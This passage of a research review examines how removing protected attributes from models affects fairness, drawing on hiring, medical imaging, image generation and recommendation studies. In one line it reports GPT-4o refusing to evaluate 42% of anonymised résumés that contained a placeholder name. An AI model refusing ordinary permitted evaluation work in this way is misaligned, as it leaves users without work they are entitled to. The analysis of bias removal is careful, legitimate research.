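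The percentages are large partly because the effects were small at first. The outputs of unaligned models depended little on anything in the profiles, and alignment increased the weight of qualifications by 235–352%. The advantages for women and Black candidates grew by more than that. The penalty for disability grew by less, so it became larger in absolute terms but smaller relative to the weight of qualifications. Greater responsiveness may also explain part of the increase in Llama's word associations, since a model that answers almost at random can't show a strong preference.

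Wang and colleagues looked for the cause of the asymmetry in Olmo-3, a model family with public training data. Training examples about safety mentioned disability nearly as often as race or gender, but advocated equal treatment of disabled people 34% less often than of women or men and 40% less often than of racial groups. In the 32-billion-parameter version, alignment shifted the final layer's contribution towards hiring for gender and race, and slightly against hiring for disability. These patterns are consistent with imbalanced training data causing the asymmetry, but nobody retrained a model on balanced data to test this.

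Whether a model looks fair depends heavily on the test. In the mortgage experiment, Gemma-3 treated names equally in a short loan application, while most aligned models responded to an explicitly stated group in a hiring profile. As in Karvonen and Marks's résumé experiment, equal outputs in one setting are weak evidence that outputs will be equal in another, whatever the model's internal state.

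### When "hidden" is the right word

A particular test can miss a model's bias. It is well established that GPT-4 passed several standard bias tests but gave stereotyped answers to indirect ones. Anyone could still observe the bias in its outputs by using a suitable prompt.

A model's stated reasons can also omit a bias. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) searched for such cases automatically, using language models to propose possible biases and write matched inputs. They counted a bias as unstated if it significantly changed decisions and the model cited it as a reason in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed. In loan applications, for example, Claude Sonnet 4 approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and cited religion in only 12.4% of the changed decisions. They use "bias" for any systematic effect, fair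 or unfair. Their matched inputs show that the stated reasons were incomplete, but not that the model was concealing anything.

Researchers have shown that models with equal outputs across groups can still represent those groups differently, and that large edits along those differences can change the models' decisions. Calling such a difference a hidden or suppressed bias is an interpretation unless they also show that it affects how the model judges people and that training weakened its influence on the outputs. Bouchouchi and colleagues come closest to showing this, because they measured the same associations in the models' internal representations and in their outputs, before and after training.

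Tripathy and Buckmann suggest that regulators could audit models by requiring developers to add demographic differences at sensitive layers and show that decisions stay the same. Without a limit on the strength of these edits, almost any model that can read a name might fail. A fairer standard would use edits about as large as the changes real applicants produce, and treat changed decisions under much larger edits as a warning about misuse or later retraining.

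## Experiments on what else changes when a feature is removed

Deleting or suppressing a feature can have the intended effect and still make a model worse in other ways. The model may become less accurate for some groups, start to rely on another cue, or lose information it needs for other tasks. Many of the relevant studies used retraining or prompts instead of editing learned features, and several concern shortcuts rather than social bias. They are therefore a better guide to which side effects to test for than to how often removal causes them.

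### Why dropping an irrelevant feature can lower accuracy

Removing a feature often lowers a model's accuracy, even when the feature has no bearing on the right answer. A post from the Stanford AI Lab gives two familiar explanations. The remaining information may be poor, as in a photo so blurred that the background helps to identify the object. Or removing the feature may damage useful information, for example if hiding a person's gender in a sports photo also hides the weights they are lifting.

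Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, found a third explanation, which applies even when the remaining information is perfect and undamaged. Suppose an outcome y depends on three inputs, and a misleading feature s depends on the same three:

y = 2z₁ + 2z₂ + 2z₃

s = z₁ + 2z₂ − 2z₃

The three inputs are enough to determine y without s. But the model has only one training example, with inputs (1, 0, 0), which give s = 1 and y = 2. Many sets of weights fit this example, and standard training tends to find the one with the smallest sum of squared weights.

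- Without s, the model puts a weight of 2 on z₁ and 0 on the rest. The sum of squares is 4.
- With s, it puts a weight of 1 on z₁ and 1 on s. The sum of squares is 2.

Substituting the formula for s shows that the second model in effect predicts 2z₁ + 2z₂ − 2z₃. Its weight for the second input happens to be right, but its weight for the third has the wrong sign.

| Inputs | True outcome | Prediction with s | Prediction without s |
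|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| (1, 1, 0) | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| (1, 0, 1) | 4 | 0 | 2 |

Deleting s therefore hurts a group whose members differ mainly on the second input and helps one whose members differ mainly on the third. (Khani and Liang's text swaps these two groups, but this result follows from their numbers.) If the second and third inputs average zero and are uncorrelated, with variances V₂ and V₃, the average squared error is 16V₃ with s and 4V₂ + 4V₃ without it, so deletion reduces this error when V₃ is more than a third of V₂.

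The second and third inputs never varied in the training data, so the data could not have shown which group would be worse off. Khani and Liang proved that balancing the data doesn't solve this. Even if the misleading feature and the outcome are independent in both the training and the test data, deleting the feature can raise or lower the error.

They then trained small neural networks to tell whether celebrities in photographs were wearing lipstick. Each network received the photo, and one version also received a separate input indicating whether the person wore earrings. Both versions had 1,000 labelled photos.

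| Group | Share of photos | Accuracy with earrings input | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% |
| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% |
| Everyone | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% |

Overall accuracy fell by one point. It fell for people who fitted the usual pattern and rose for people who didn't, which narrowed the gap between the best and worst groups from 62 points to 26. A developer who wants equal accuracy across groups would consider this a success. The earrings were still visible in the photos, so the experiment is more like deleting a column from a lender's records than erasing a learned feature.

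The losses are more troubling in their experiment on toxic comments, where they replaced 17 identity terms, such as "gay" and "black", with a placeholder. Overall accuracy fell from 90.1% to 89.0%. The largest gap between terms in the share of toxic comments caught shrank from 70.1 points to 28.4. But accuracy on toxic comments containing "gay" dropped by 40 points, while accuracy on harmless ones rose by 19. The filter would have removed harmless comments from fewer gay users, but more of them would have seen abuse that it missed. Part of the 40-point drop is only apparent, because annotators had labelled some harmless comments, such as "username is gay", as toxic.

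These effects come from having too little training data. In a third experiment, on handwritten digits, the difference between the two kinds of model shrank when Khani and Liang used more training examples. The explanation therefore matters most for small datasets and for groups that are rare in larger ones.

### Reliance that moves to another cue

Models usually have more than one misleading cue available. Khani and Liang extended their example to two such features, s₁ and s₂, both equal to 1 in the single training example. The model splits the outcome of 2 evenly, giving the first input and each misleading feature a weight of 2/3. If the developer deletes s₂, the weight on s₁ rises from 2/3 to 1. The same thing happened on a small scale with the celebrity photos, where deleting an input for hair colour made the network more sensitive to earrings. Accuracy for people wearing only earrings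 fell from 37.0% to 33.3%.

In *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?*, Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023) tested language models for this more thoroughly. They built six tasks and planted in each two cues that were unrelated to each other and to the real task. In one task, the model had to decide whether two sentences meant the same thing, such as "What the group hate most is the sickness" and the same sentence ending in "illness". The first cue replaced "hate" with "like" in matching pairs and with "love" in the others. The second added an opening phrase to each sentence, using the same phrase for both sentences in matching pairs and different phrases in the others.

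The researchers then used three methods to train BERT not to rely on the first cue. Reweighting reduces the influence of examples that can be classified correctly from the cue alone. Product of experts pairs the main model with a second one that uses only the cue, so the main model has to learn something else. Confidence regularization trains the model to make less confident predictions when the cue is present.

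Before this training, BERT's answers agreed with the first cue 85–99% of the time, where 50% would mean that BERT did not rely on the cue. Reweighting and product of experts brought this down to about 50% in every task. The table shows how often the answers agreed with the second cue, which none of the methods targeted.

| Task | Before | Reweighting | Product of experts | Confidence regularization |
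|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare first numbers | 53% | 59% | 60% | 59% |
| Compare sums | 61% | 90% | 63% | 56% |
| Check divisibility of sums | 69% | 100% | 99% | 76% |
| Synonyms and antonyms | 75% | 100% | 100% | 83% |
| Logical statements | 64% | 90% | 75% | 63% |
| Commonsense pronouns | 73% | 100% | 100% | 65% |

The first two methods increased reliance on the second cue in all six tasks. Confidence regularization increased it in three tasks and reduced it slightly in the other three, but it often left the model relying more on the targeted cue than the other two methods did. Reweighting would have looked almost perfect to a developer who tested only the targeted cue. But on sentence pairs with neither cue, accuracy on the synonym task was 67.6% before reweighting and 67.1% after, so reweighting had not taught the model more about synonyms.

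The shift was largest where the real task was hardest. BERT could compare two numbers, so a second cue was less useful there, but on the divisibility and pronoun tasks it did no better than chance when both cues were absent. In a separate experiment without a second cue, its performance on those tasks remained at chance after debiasing. A lender could run into the same problem. If the records contain little information about who can repay, a model barred from using postcodes will rely on whatever else reproduces the past approvals, such as an applicant's college.

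Ravichander and colleagues used at most two artificial cues at a time and changed the training instead of editing representations, but they found the same pattern in a newer language model, DeBERTa-large. They also tried deleting every training example that contained the first cue. When some training labels were wrong, the resulting models relied more on the second cue than those trained with any other method they compared.

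Image models behave similarly. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) credits Li and colleagues (2023) with documenting the "Whac-a-Mole" effect, in which suppressing one visual shortcut makes a model rely more on another. The UrbanCars benchmark makes this effect easy to study because each picture combines a car, a background and an extra object. According to *Inference Dynamics* (2026), the object matches the type of car in 95% of training images, while the 1,000 test images cover all combinations of car, background and object. A model that stops using the background can still do very well in training by using the object, but researchers can tell which cue it relies on from its mistakes on the test images.

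Nobody can yet predict when the effect will occur. *MiMu* (2025) introduces a method for reducing several shortcuts at once. It leaves open how the shortcuts interact, but suggests that a weak shortcut may sometimes reduce the influence of a strong one.

### Reducing one social bias and raising another

Social biases might trade off in the same way, although the evidence is more mixed. Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, tried to reduce bias about gender, race, religion or profession in ten language models, then measured all four. They used four methods, which made 160 experiments:

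- projecting out a bias direction in the second-to-last layer;
- doing the same in the last five layers;
- telling the model in the prompt to avoid the bias;
- BiasEdit, which changes some of the model's weights.

Their test, StereoSet, gives a model an opening such as "My neighbor is Hispanic" and three continuations, one stereotyped, one contrary to the stereotype and one irrelevant. The stereotype score S is the percentage of cases in which the model finds the stereotyped continuation likelier than the contrary one, so 50 is ideal. The coherence score C is the percentage in which it prefers at least one of these two to the irrelevant one. Chand and colleagues combined them:

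combined score = C × min(S, 100 − S) / 50

The combined score improved significantly for the targeted bias in 20.6% of experiments. It worsened significantly in 31.5% of the measurements of other biases.

The combined score also falls when a model becomes less coherent, so those figures don't show that bias rose in 31.5% of cases. A model with a coherence of 90 and a stereotype score of 60 gets a combined score of 72. If an edit lowers these to 75 and 55, the bias has halved, but the combined score drops to 67.5. The benchmark also has only 78 examples about religion, the category with the largest gains and losses.

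The projection edits also often failed to reduce the targeted bias. Projecting in one layer lowered the targeted stereotype score in 35% of runs, and projecting in five layers lowered it in 42.5%. BiasEdit lowered it in 72.5% of runs, but in one run it cut coherence by more than 20%. Much of the damage therefore came from edits that did not reduce the targeted bias. Some experiments did show a trade-off, in which the stereotype score fell for the target but rose for another group.

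A second test used preference training, which rewards a model for choosing one answer over another. In *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026) trained three models on questions about gender from BBQ, the multiple-choice test that Martra and colleagues used for their pruned models. They then tested them on BBQ's other attributes, such as age, religion and disability. Average accuracy rose by 14.5 points for Mistral 7B, 7.6 for Llama 3.1 8B and 3.7 for Qwen 2.5 7B, and no attribute got worse overall.

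Some questions give too little information to answer, so the right answer is "unknown". On these questions, accuracy about physical appearance fell in all three models (p < 0.001), and Llama also got worse on sexual orientation and disability. The averages did not show these declines. Testing ten attributes in three models meant about 30 comparisons, so one or two results below p = 0.05 would be unsurprising even if the training had no effect. The disability result could be one of these, but the result for appearance is too consistent to be chance.

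Accuracy doesn't measure whether the new mistakes followed stereotypes or went against them. Some of the overall gain was also unrelated to bias, because Mistral had often failed to answer in the required format before training. Paraschou and colleagues cite a larger effect in conventional classifiers. Chen and colleagues found in 2024 that improving fairness for one attribute reduced fairness for others in 57.5% of cases on average.

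Spillover can also be beneficial. *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models* (2026) reports that debiasing for gender and race alone also improved scores for religion, nationality, socioeconomic status and physical appearance. Physical appearance was the attribute that got worse in the preference-training experiment. On another benchmark, CrowS-Pairs, BERT's overall stereotype score fell from 60.5 to 51.9, close to the ideal of 50. The smaller TinyBERT's score fell from 58.2 to 46.2, past the ideal and into favoring the opposite of the stereotypes. Biases are evidently connected in these models, but no study has established which combinations of model, method and attribute make spillover helpful or harmful.

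### Losing distinctions that matter

Some questions have different correct answers for different groups. A person who asks which workplace adjustments the law requires may need an answer that accounts for a disability, and a doctor may need to know a patient's sex. If a model treats every mention of a group as irrelevant, it will get such questions wrong.

Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, built eight benchmarks of 2,000 questions each to measure this ability. The right answer distinguishes between groups in half of the questions and treats them alike in the other half. For example, a shop that bans headgear may have to make an exception for a hijab but not for a baseball cap, because US law requires employers to accommodate religious practice.

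Four benchmarks cover facts and law, and four depend on stated values. One of the values benchmarks asks whether it would be more harmful to assume that a man with a briefcase failed to understand a discussion or that a man in a wheelchair did. The intended answer is the man in the wheelchair, because that assumption repeats a stereotype. Someone who rejects that view of harm can leave the benchmark out.

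Difference awareness measures how often the model picks the correct group when a question calls for a distinction. Contextual awareness measures how often the model is correct when it picks a group. Suppose a model picks the correct group in 600 of 1,000 questions that call for a distinction, never picks the wrong one, and picks a group in 200 of 1,000 questions that don't. Its difference awareness is 0.6, and its contextual awareness is 600/800, or 0.75. If a new instruction reduces these counts to 300 and 50, contextual awareness rises to 0.86, but difference awareness falls to 0.3.

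Gemma-2 9B and GPT-4o scored at least 0.95 out of 1 on standard fairness tests but seldom reached 0.75 on the new measures. A model that ignored group differences altogether could pass 32 of the 37 earlier benchmarks reviewed. Across ten models, the more capable ones had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness.

They also gave three of the larger models four different instructions to be unbiased, and difference awareness fell in nearly every case. Models that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation now answered that neither sex was. The main exception was a benchmark about asylum claims, perhaps because the instructions made the models less willing to deny asylum to both groups. Prompts that encouraged the models to notice differences led them to make distinctions where none were justified.

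This is good evidence that a general instruction to ignore groups can cause factual errors. It is only indirect evidence about removing features, because the team changed nothing inside the models. The models all date from 2024 or earlier, and the benchmarks leave out medical reasons for treating groups differently. The need for an attribute also varies by task. Kim and colleagues' chest X-ray models barely needed information about patients' sex to detect disease. Holstege and colleagues' experiment on Llama 2 is the closest test of an internal edit, and there LEACE slightly weakened legitimate gender information.

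### Erased concepts in image generators

Developers of image generators use similar methods to remove copyrighted logos, celebrities' faces or sexual content. *EMMA* (Wei, Nakashima and Garcia, December 2025) tested five of these methods on 206 concepts in versions of Stable Diffusion. Most earlier tests used prompts that named the erased concept. *EMMA* also used prompts that described the concept without naming it. For example, after "dog" was erased, a prompt might ask for a loyal companion with a wagging tail.

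For everyday objects, the table shows how often the concept was absent from the images. The last two columns show how often the model still drew other objects correctly.

| Method | Absent when named | Absent when described at length | Unrelated objects still drawn | Similar objects still drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Stable Diffusion 1.4) | 5.7% | 23.2% | 94.4% | 94.5% |
| MACE | 98.6% | 70.5% | 91.6% | 79.4% |
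| UCE | 82.6% | 73.8% | 93.4% | 86.0% |
| ESD | 89.7% | 61.7% | 87.8% | 74.6% |

MACE almost always suppressed an object when the prompt named it, but the object still appeared in 29.5% of images when the prompt described it instead. The rate for the unedited model was 76.8%, so the erasure extended beyond the name but was incomplete. The edits also damaged related concepts. For example, removing "bicycle" made the models worse at generating motorbikes.

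Such figures need to be compared with the original model's. MACE appears to prevent the model from drawing celebrities from descriptions 97.6% of the time, but the original model already failed to draw the right person 92.5% of the time.

Wei and colleagues also checked for changes in demographic skew. They generated images from neutral prompts such as "a person" and measured how similar these were to images of men and women:

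skew = average similarity to images of men − average similarity to images of women

After ESD erased objects, this figure rose from 0.005 to 0.014, so the neutral images had moved closer to the images of men. It also rose when ESD erased celebrities, art styles, sexual and violent content, or logos. None of these erasures targeted gender, so the change was a side effect.

The evidence on ethnicity is weaker. Wei and colleagues write that ESD also consistently increased ethnic skew, but in their results its skew towards White people over Black people fell from 0.031 to between 0.024 and 0.028, and its skew towards White people over Asian people stayed the same or fell. UCE and MACE had mixed effects, while FMN reduced both kinds of skew, starting from a more skewed version of Stable Diffusion. The changes are small differences in a similarity score, and it is unclear how many more men a user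 would see.

### Narrower edits, preserved information and wider tests

Changing less of the model is an obvious way to limit these side effects. Shan and Mueller's feature edits and Karvonen and Marks's affine edit did little damage to the other abilities tested, but a narrow edit can still target the wrong features, as happened when education bias worsened. In Chand and colleagues' experiments, the narrowest edit was the least effective. Researchers have tested fairly often whether narrow edits reduce general ability, but seldom whether they reduce difference awareness.

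Khani and Liang tried to preserve accuracy without the earrings input. They used the network that had this input to label 50,000 more photos, then trained a new network without it on those labels and the original ones. The new network recovered most of the lost accuracy, reaching 83.2%, and accuracy for people wearing only earrings stayed at 58.7%.

In their linear model, however, the same procedure reproduces the original predictions exactly. The new model has weights of 2, 2 and −2 on the three inputs, so it reconstructs the misleading feature from the others. If that feature were a protected attribute, the model would be using proxies for it. This didn't happen in the celebrity experiment, but the procedure helped little on toxic comments, and it may not remove an attribute's influence. SPLINCE has better theoretical support, but it exaggerated legitimate gender information in Llama 2.

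Testing more groups and tasks is the safest of these responses because it does not change the model. Chand and colleagues recommend it before any debiased model is used, and the decline on questions about physical appearance shows why the tests should also separate different kinds of question. However, they measured each category separately, so a model could pass and still treat people who belong to several categories, such as older disabled women, badly. They also suggest removing biases one at a time, starting with the most independent, but did not test this.

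Wider testing covers only the groups and cues that someone has thought to include. In Ravichander and colleagues' experiments, the second cue would have gone unnoticed if they hadn't planted it. More data of the same kind won't necessarily expose such a cue. *Peel, Don't Whack* points out that two causal explanations can fit the same training data but imply that different features will remain reliable. To decide between them, a developer needs extra information, such as group labels or edited examples in which only the suspected cue changes.

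## Evidence from hiring, medicine and recommendation systems

An employer that pays to use a commercial language model usually can't edit the model's learned features. It can only choose what information to give the model, for example by deleting names from job applications. Outside the laboratory, removing a protected attribute therefore mostly means withholding information. How well that works depends largely on how many of the remaining details also indicate that attribute.

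Little of the evidence comes from deployed systems. In most studies, researchers test models on realistic documents or archived records, and the models' answers affect nobody.

### Résumés without names

Amazon once trained a résumé-screening system on its own hiring history and dropped it because it disadvantaged women. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (Leininger, Veit and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the system had learned to penalise terms and experiences more common among women, which deleting names would not have removed. Three studies from 2026 test anonymised résumés more systematically, though all three are simulations with no real employers or applicants.

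*Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, March 2026) tested résumés without names, written for 100 real job advertisements in Singapore. Each résumé had 41 versions with the same qualifications. Forty included languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies typical of one of four ethnic groups and one of two genders, and one had none of these additions.

Language models could identify the intended group almost perfectly. The table shows Gemini 3 Flash's F1 score, where 1 is perfect, as the researchers revealed more of the added information.

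| Information shown | F1 for gender | F1 for ethnicity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.472 | 0.130 |
| Languages | 0.474 | 0.97–0.99 |
| Languages, activities | 0.774 | 0.97–0.99 |
| Languages, activities, volunteering | 0.861 | 0.97–0.99 |
| All four | 0.980 | 0.972 |

Ethnicity depended almost entirely on one line of the résumé. Gender was spread over three, and each made the guess more accurate.

The additions also affected decisions. Tan and colleagues had 18 models compare each version with the plain one and, separately, score every version out of 100. Chinese men did best on average in both tests, while Indian and Malay candidates tended to do worst. The gap between the best and worst groups averaged about 6 percentage points, both in the share of comparisons won and in how often a version got the top score for its job. Asking the models for a short explanation did not reliably narrow the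 gaps, which grew slightly on average.

Some of the added details may be relevant to the job, since a robotics club suggests technical interest, but relevance can't be the whole explanation. The Chinese version still won most often in a further test with four models, where the versions differed only in the languages listed and no job required any particular language. Tan and colleagues deliberately chose strongly stereotyped details, so their figures measure how vulnerable the models are and do not estimate discrimination in actual hiring.

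Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues found what looks like the opposite result in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (June 2026). They converted 60 American résumés into the standard Japanese format and made 24 versions of each, using twelve male and twelve female first names with the surname Sato. Five models scored the candidates from 1 to 10. On average, the same résumé scored 0.162 points higher with a female name.

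The researchers then tried two remedies. Telling the models to disregard name and gender lowered women's advantage by an estimated 0.023 points, too little to distinguish from no effect. They tested only one wording, but Karvonen and Marks had found instructions similarly unreliable. Automatically deleting the names worked far better, reducing women's advantage of 0.139 points by 0.135 in a comparison that left out GPT-4o.

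This second result was inevitable because the name was the only difference between the male and female versions. Deleting it made the two prompts identical, so any remaining difference in scores was noise. The experiment confirms that the filter found every name and that names had affected the models' scores. It can't show that real Japanese résumés are free of gender signals once the name is removed. They normally include a photograph, for example.

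The filter replaced each name with a placeholder marking a private person, and GPT-4o unexpectedly refused to evaluate 42% of the résumés containing the placeholder.

### One carrier or many

The two studies' findings are compatible because the effect of deleting one clue depends on how many others carry the same information. Suppose men and women apply in equal numbers, and a résumé contains four independent clues, each three times as common among men. One clue alone makes the odds that the applicant is a man 3 to 1, and all four together make them 3 × 3 × 3 × 3, or 81 to 1, a probability of 99%. Deleting one of the four still leaves odds of 27 to 1, or 96%. If the name is the only clue, deleting it returns the odds to even.

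Hoffstedde and colleagues built résumés with one detail that indicated the applicant's demographic group, while Tan and colleagues included several. Real résumés are probably more like Tan and colleagues', as the college affiliations in Karvonen and Marks's experiment suggested. Deleting names is still worthwhile where the model reacts mainly to names, and unlike an instruction, it prevents the model from using them.

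An AI system used earlier in the hiring process can add new clues to a candidate's gender or ethnicity. Leininger and colleagues tested this in September in another simulation. They took 30 real, anonymous profiles from a German job-matching company and had language models write a résumé from each profile for each of 40 names, half male and half female, half German and half Turkish. They then deleted the names and neutralised gendered job titles, so that "Beraterin" (a female consultant) became "Berater". Finally, they trained a simple classifier on word frequencies to guess which kind of name each résumé had been written for.

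| Model that wrote the résumés | Accuracy for gender | Accuracy for ethnicity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 82.5% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 87.7% | 52.1% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 67.0% | 50.0% |

Random guessing would be right half the time. The most revealing word was "Fachkraft", a gender-neutral term for a specialist, which the models used more for women. For men, GPT-4o mini preferred "Fachmann", the masculine form. The cleaning step merged "Fachmann" and "Fachfrau" into one term but left "Fachkraft" alone, so the choice between "Fachkraft" and the merged term remained visible. The profiles contained no information about gender, so the models must have added the signal after seeing a name.

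Applicants could avoid this by leaving their name out when they ask a chatbot to write a résumé. The low figures for ethnicity are only partly reassuring, because a classifier that counts single words may miss subtler patterns. The study measured only inference and included no hiring decisions, so it is unknown whether a screening model would react to "Fachkraft".

### An algorithm that never used race

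The best-known field study, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019), examined a commercial algorithm that health systems used to choose patients with complex needs for extra care. The algorithm did not use race, but it was less likely to select Black patients than equally sick White patients.

The bias arose because the algorithm predicted future medical costs as a stand-in for medical need. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* explains that White patients incur higher costs than equally sick patients from racial minorities because access to care is unequal.

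A hypothetical example shows why hiding race from the model doesn't help. Suppose each chronic condition costs $2,000 a year for White patients but $1,500 for Black patients, who see doctors less often. The programme accepts anyone with predicted costs above $7,000. A White patient with four conditions costs $8,000 and gets in, while a Black patient with four costs $6,000 and would need a fifth to qualify. A model can predict these costs perfectly from past bills without knowing anyone's race.

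Comparing accuracy across groups would not reveal the problem either. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* notes that cost predictions in this case were equally good for Black and White patients. Erasing every trace of race from the model would equalise selection rates, but an equal rate is still too low for a group that is sicker on average.

The remedy was to predict something closer to need. According to *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service*, correcting the disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. Developers may not need much data to spot a bad target. In the work on detecting racial biases, a sample of 1,024 patients, balanced by race, was enough to show which of three possible targets (total costs, avoidable costs and active chronic conditions)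 would produce the least bias.

With a better target, withholding race could even do harm. In the invented example, a past bill of $6,000 corresponds to three conditions for a White patient and four for a Black patient. A model that predicts conditions from bills without using race has to give both patients the same estimate, so it will tend to underestimate how sick the Black patient is.

Obermeyer and colleagues could trace the cause because they had both the algorithm's scores and independent measures of health, which is unusual. They studied only one algorithm at one academic medical centre, a limit that *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* repeats. The size of the gap may therefore differ elsewhere.

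### Race in medical images

Leaving race out is harder when the input is an image. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) showed that models can predict patients' self-reported race from X-rays, which doctors can't do. The predictions remained accurate even after the researchers degraded the images, so there was no obvious detail to crop or blur. The researchers worked with existing images and did not observe a diagnostic system in use.

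Models can also learn race or ethnicity from vital signs alone, according to *Bias in vital signs?* (Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues, 2025). In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (Duffy, Clarke and colleagues, 2022), models predicted age and sex accurately from heart ultrasound videos, including at other hospitals, but their predictions of race were less accurate and transferred poorly between hospitals. When predicting race, the models seemed to be detecting other characteristics that happened to be more common in one racial group.

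Tests of whether removing demographic information makes diagnosis fairer have so far used only archived images, and no hospital used the altered models to treat anyone. Kim and colleagues found that erasing race barely changed the accuracy gap between racial groups. Askari and Golnari's results are more encouraging for age. They measured underdiagnosis, the rate at which a model labels sick patients as healthy, before and after using LEACE to erase sex, race and age together. They compared each age group's rate with that of patients aged 60 to 80.

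| Underdiagnosis gap | BiomedCLIP, before | BiomedCLIP, after | RAD-DINO, before | RAD-DINO, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 0.167 | 0.054 | 0.136 | 0.101 |
| 40 to 60 | 0.086 | 0.035 | 0.069 | 0.051 |
| Black, compared with White | 0.095 | 0.044 | 0.106 | 0.096 |

The underdiagnosis gap for young patients shrank by two-thirds with BiomedCLIP and by a quarter with RAD-DINO. Erasure had also worked better on BiomedCLIP, where a nonlinear probe's score for age fell to 0.561, close to chance, compared with 0.692 on RAD-DINO. With only two models, the link between better erasure and a larger reduction in the gap may be a coincidence. For patients over 80, BiomedCLIP went from slightly less underdiagnosis than the reference group to slightly more.

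The evidence on race is weaker. Askari and Golnari treat the drop in the gap from 0.095 to 0.044 as only suggestive, because the range of plausible values includes no change. They also erased all three attributes at once, so even a clear improvement would not show that removing race had caused it. The gap can also narrow because missed diagnoses rise in one group, rather than fall in the other. Overall diagnostic performance (AUROC) fell by about 0.02 for BiomedCLIP and 0.01 for RAD-DINO.

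Parikh and colleagues reported a wider equalized-odds gap on the Dutch dataset but got a different result on chest X-rays in the same paper. They made disease rates unequal between men and women by removing half of the women with the disease from the data. They then trained models to hide sex, either across all patients or separately among those with and without the disease.

| Condition and method | Best probe for sex (AUROC) | Equalized-odds gap | Gap in reliability of positive results | Diagnostic AUROC |
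|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid in the lungs, ordinary training | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.84 |
| Sex hidden overall | 0.62 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Sex hidden within each label | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.83 |
| Enlarged heart, ordinary training | 0.98 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.85 |
| Sex hidden overall | 0.64 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.84 |
| Sex hidden within each label | 0.62 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.84 |

Both methods narrowed the equalized-odds gap with almost no loss of accuracy, and hiding sex within each label worked better. The ordinary models had encoded sex far more strongly than the diagnosis required, so much of that information could be removed without harm. Some of it remained, and Parikh and colleagues suspect that many reported benefits of removal depend on the removal being incomplete.

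The fourth column shows the gap between men and women in how often a positive result is correct. This gap nearly doubled when sex was hidden overall, a problem that the other columns don't show. A doctor would need to trust a positive result more for one sex than for the other.

In *Representation Disentanglement for Fair Chest X-Ray Diagnosis*, Sun, Li and Sun (2026) report a method that removed 59% of the demographic structure in a model's representations, by their own measure, with a slight loss of accuracy. The 59% figure concerns how well demographics can be inferred from the representations, not the model's outcomes. They tested the method on 34,809 images from eight groups defined by combinations of age, sex and ethnicity, and report fairer results across the groups. Few other studies look at such combinations.

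In 2024, William Lotter reported that the way an X-ray was taken influences how models recognise race, and that correcting for this reduced underdiagnosis bias. If this holds up, some of what models use to recognise race comes from differences in how hospitals image their patients, which developers can correct for without removing information about patients' anatomy.

### A podcast recommender trained without gender

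Recommendation systems depend on behaviour, which can reveal a great deal about a person. Beattie, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation Framework for Understanding Sensitive Attribute Association Bias*, studied a podcast recommender at Spotify, where they worked. The model gives each user and podcast a vector, which other parts of the system use to choose recommendations. Gender was one of the model's inputs. The team trained versions with and without it and compared their vectors for 19,000 users and 31,181 podcasts.

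The team used the kind of model the company runs in production but did all the training and testing offline, so the study is a simulation with real listening data.

| | Trained with gender | Trained without gender |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of predicting gender from a user's vector | 99.3% | about 82–83% |
| Accuracy of predicting gender from three podcasts a user played | 83.2% | 82.9% |
| Difference in gender association between true-crime and sports podcasts | 612 | 481 |
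| The same difference, relative to the spread of scores | 1.81 | 1.78 |

Removing gender as an input made users' vectors reveal less about their gender, although someone could still guess it correctly from the vectors about four times in five. It made almost no difference to how much the vectors for podcasts in a user's history revealed about gender, so any other system that receives the podcast vectors could pick up gender from them.

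The last two rows measure how much more closely true-crime podcasts are associated with female users, and sports podcasts with male users. The raw difference fell by 22%, which Beattie and colleagues count as a significant improvement. But the spread of the scores shrank almost as much, so relative to that spread, the two genres were nearly as far apart as before. Sent-debias similarly shrank the gender signal in BERT without mixing the groups.

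The listening history still carries information about gender, and a recommender can't work without it. It also isn't obvious that a recommender should avoid using it, since men do listen to more sports podcasts and many of them presumably want more. Beattie and colleagues worry about a model that pushes people towards gendered listening they would not have chosen, but they measured vectors, not recommendations, so we can't tell from the study whether this happened or whether dropping gender reduced it.

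### Measuring how far a feature acts as a proxy

Developers must decide which inputs reveal too much before withholding information. Lenders often sort inputs into green, yellow and red lists using a mix of judgement and correlation. In November, Sharma (2026) proposed a more consistent test in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*. Sharma works for Upstart, a lending marketplace that funded the research and has patent applications pending on the methods. The experiments use synthetic and public data, not a lender's decisions.

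The test looks for the most revealing value of a feature. For each value, or range of values, it calculates the share of people who belong to the protected group. It flags the feature if the highest share reaches a threshold T:

T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ)

Here π is the group's share of the whole population, and B is the maximum strength of evidence the developer will tolerate. A value has a strength of 19 if it is 19 times as common inside the group as outside it. If the group makes up 20% of applicants and B is 19, the threshold is 3.8/4.6, or 83%.

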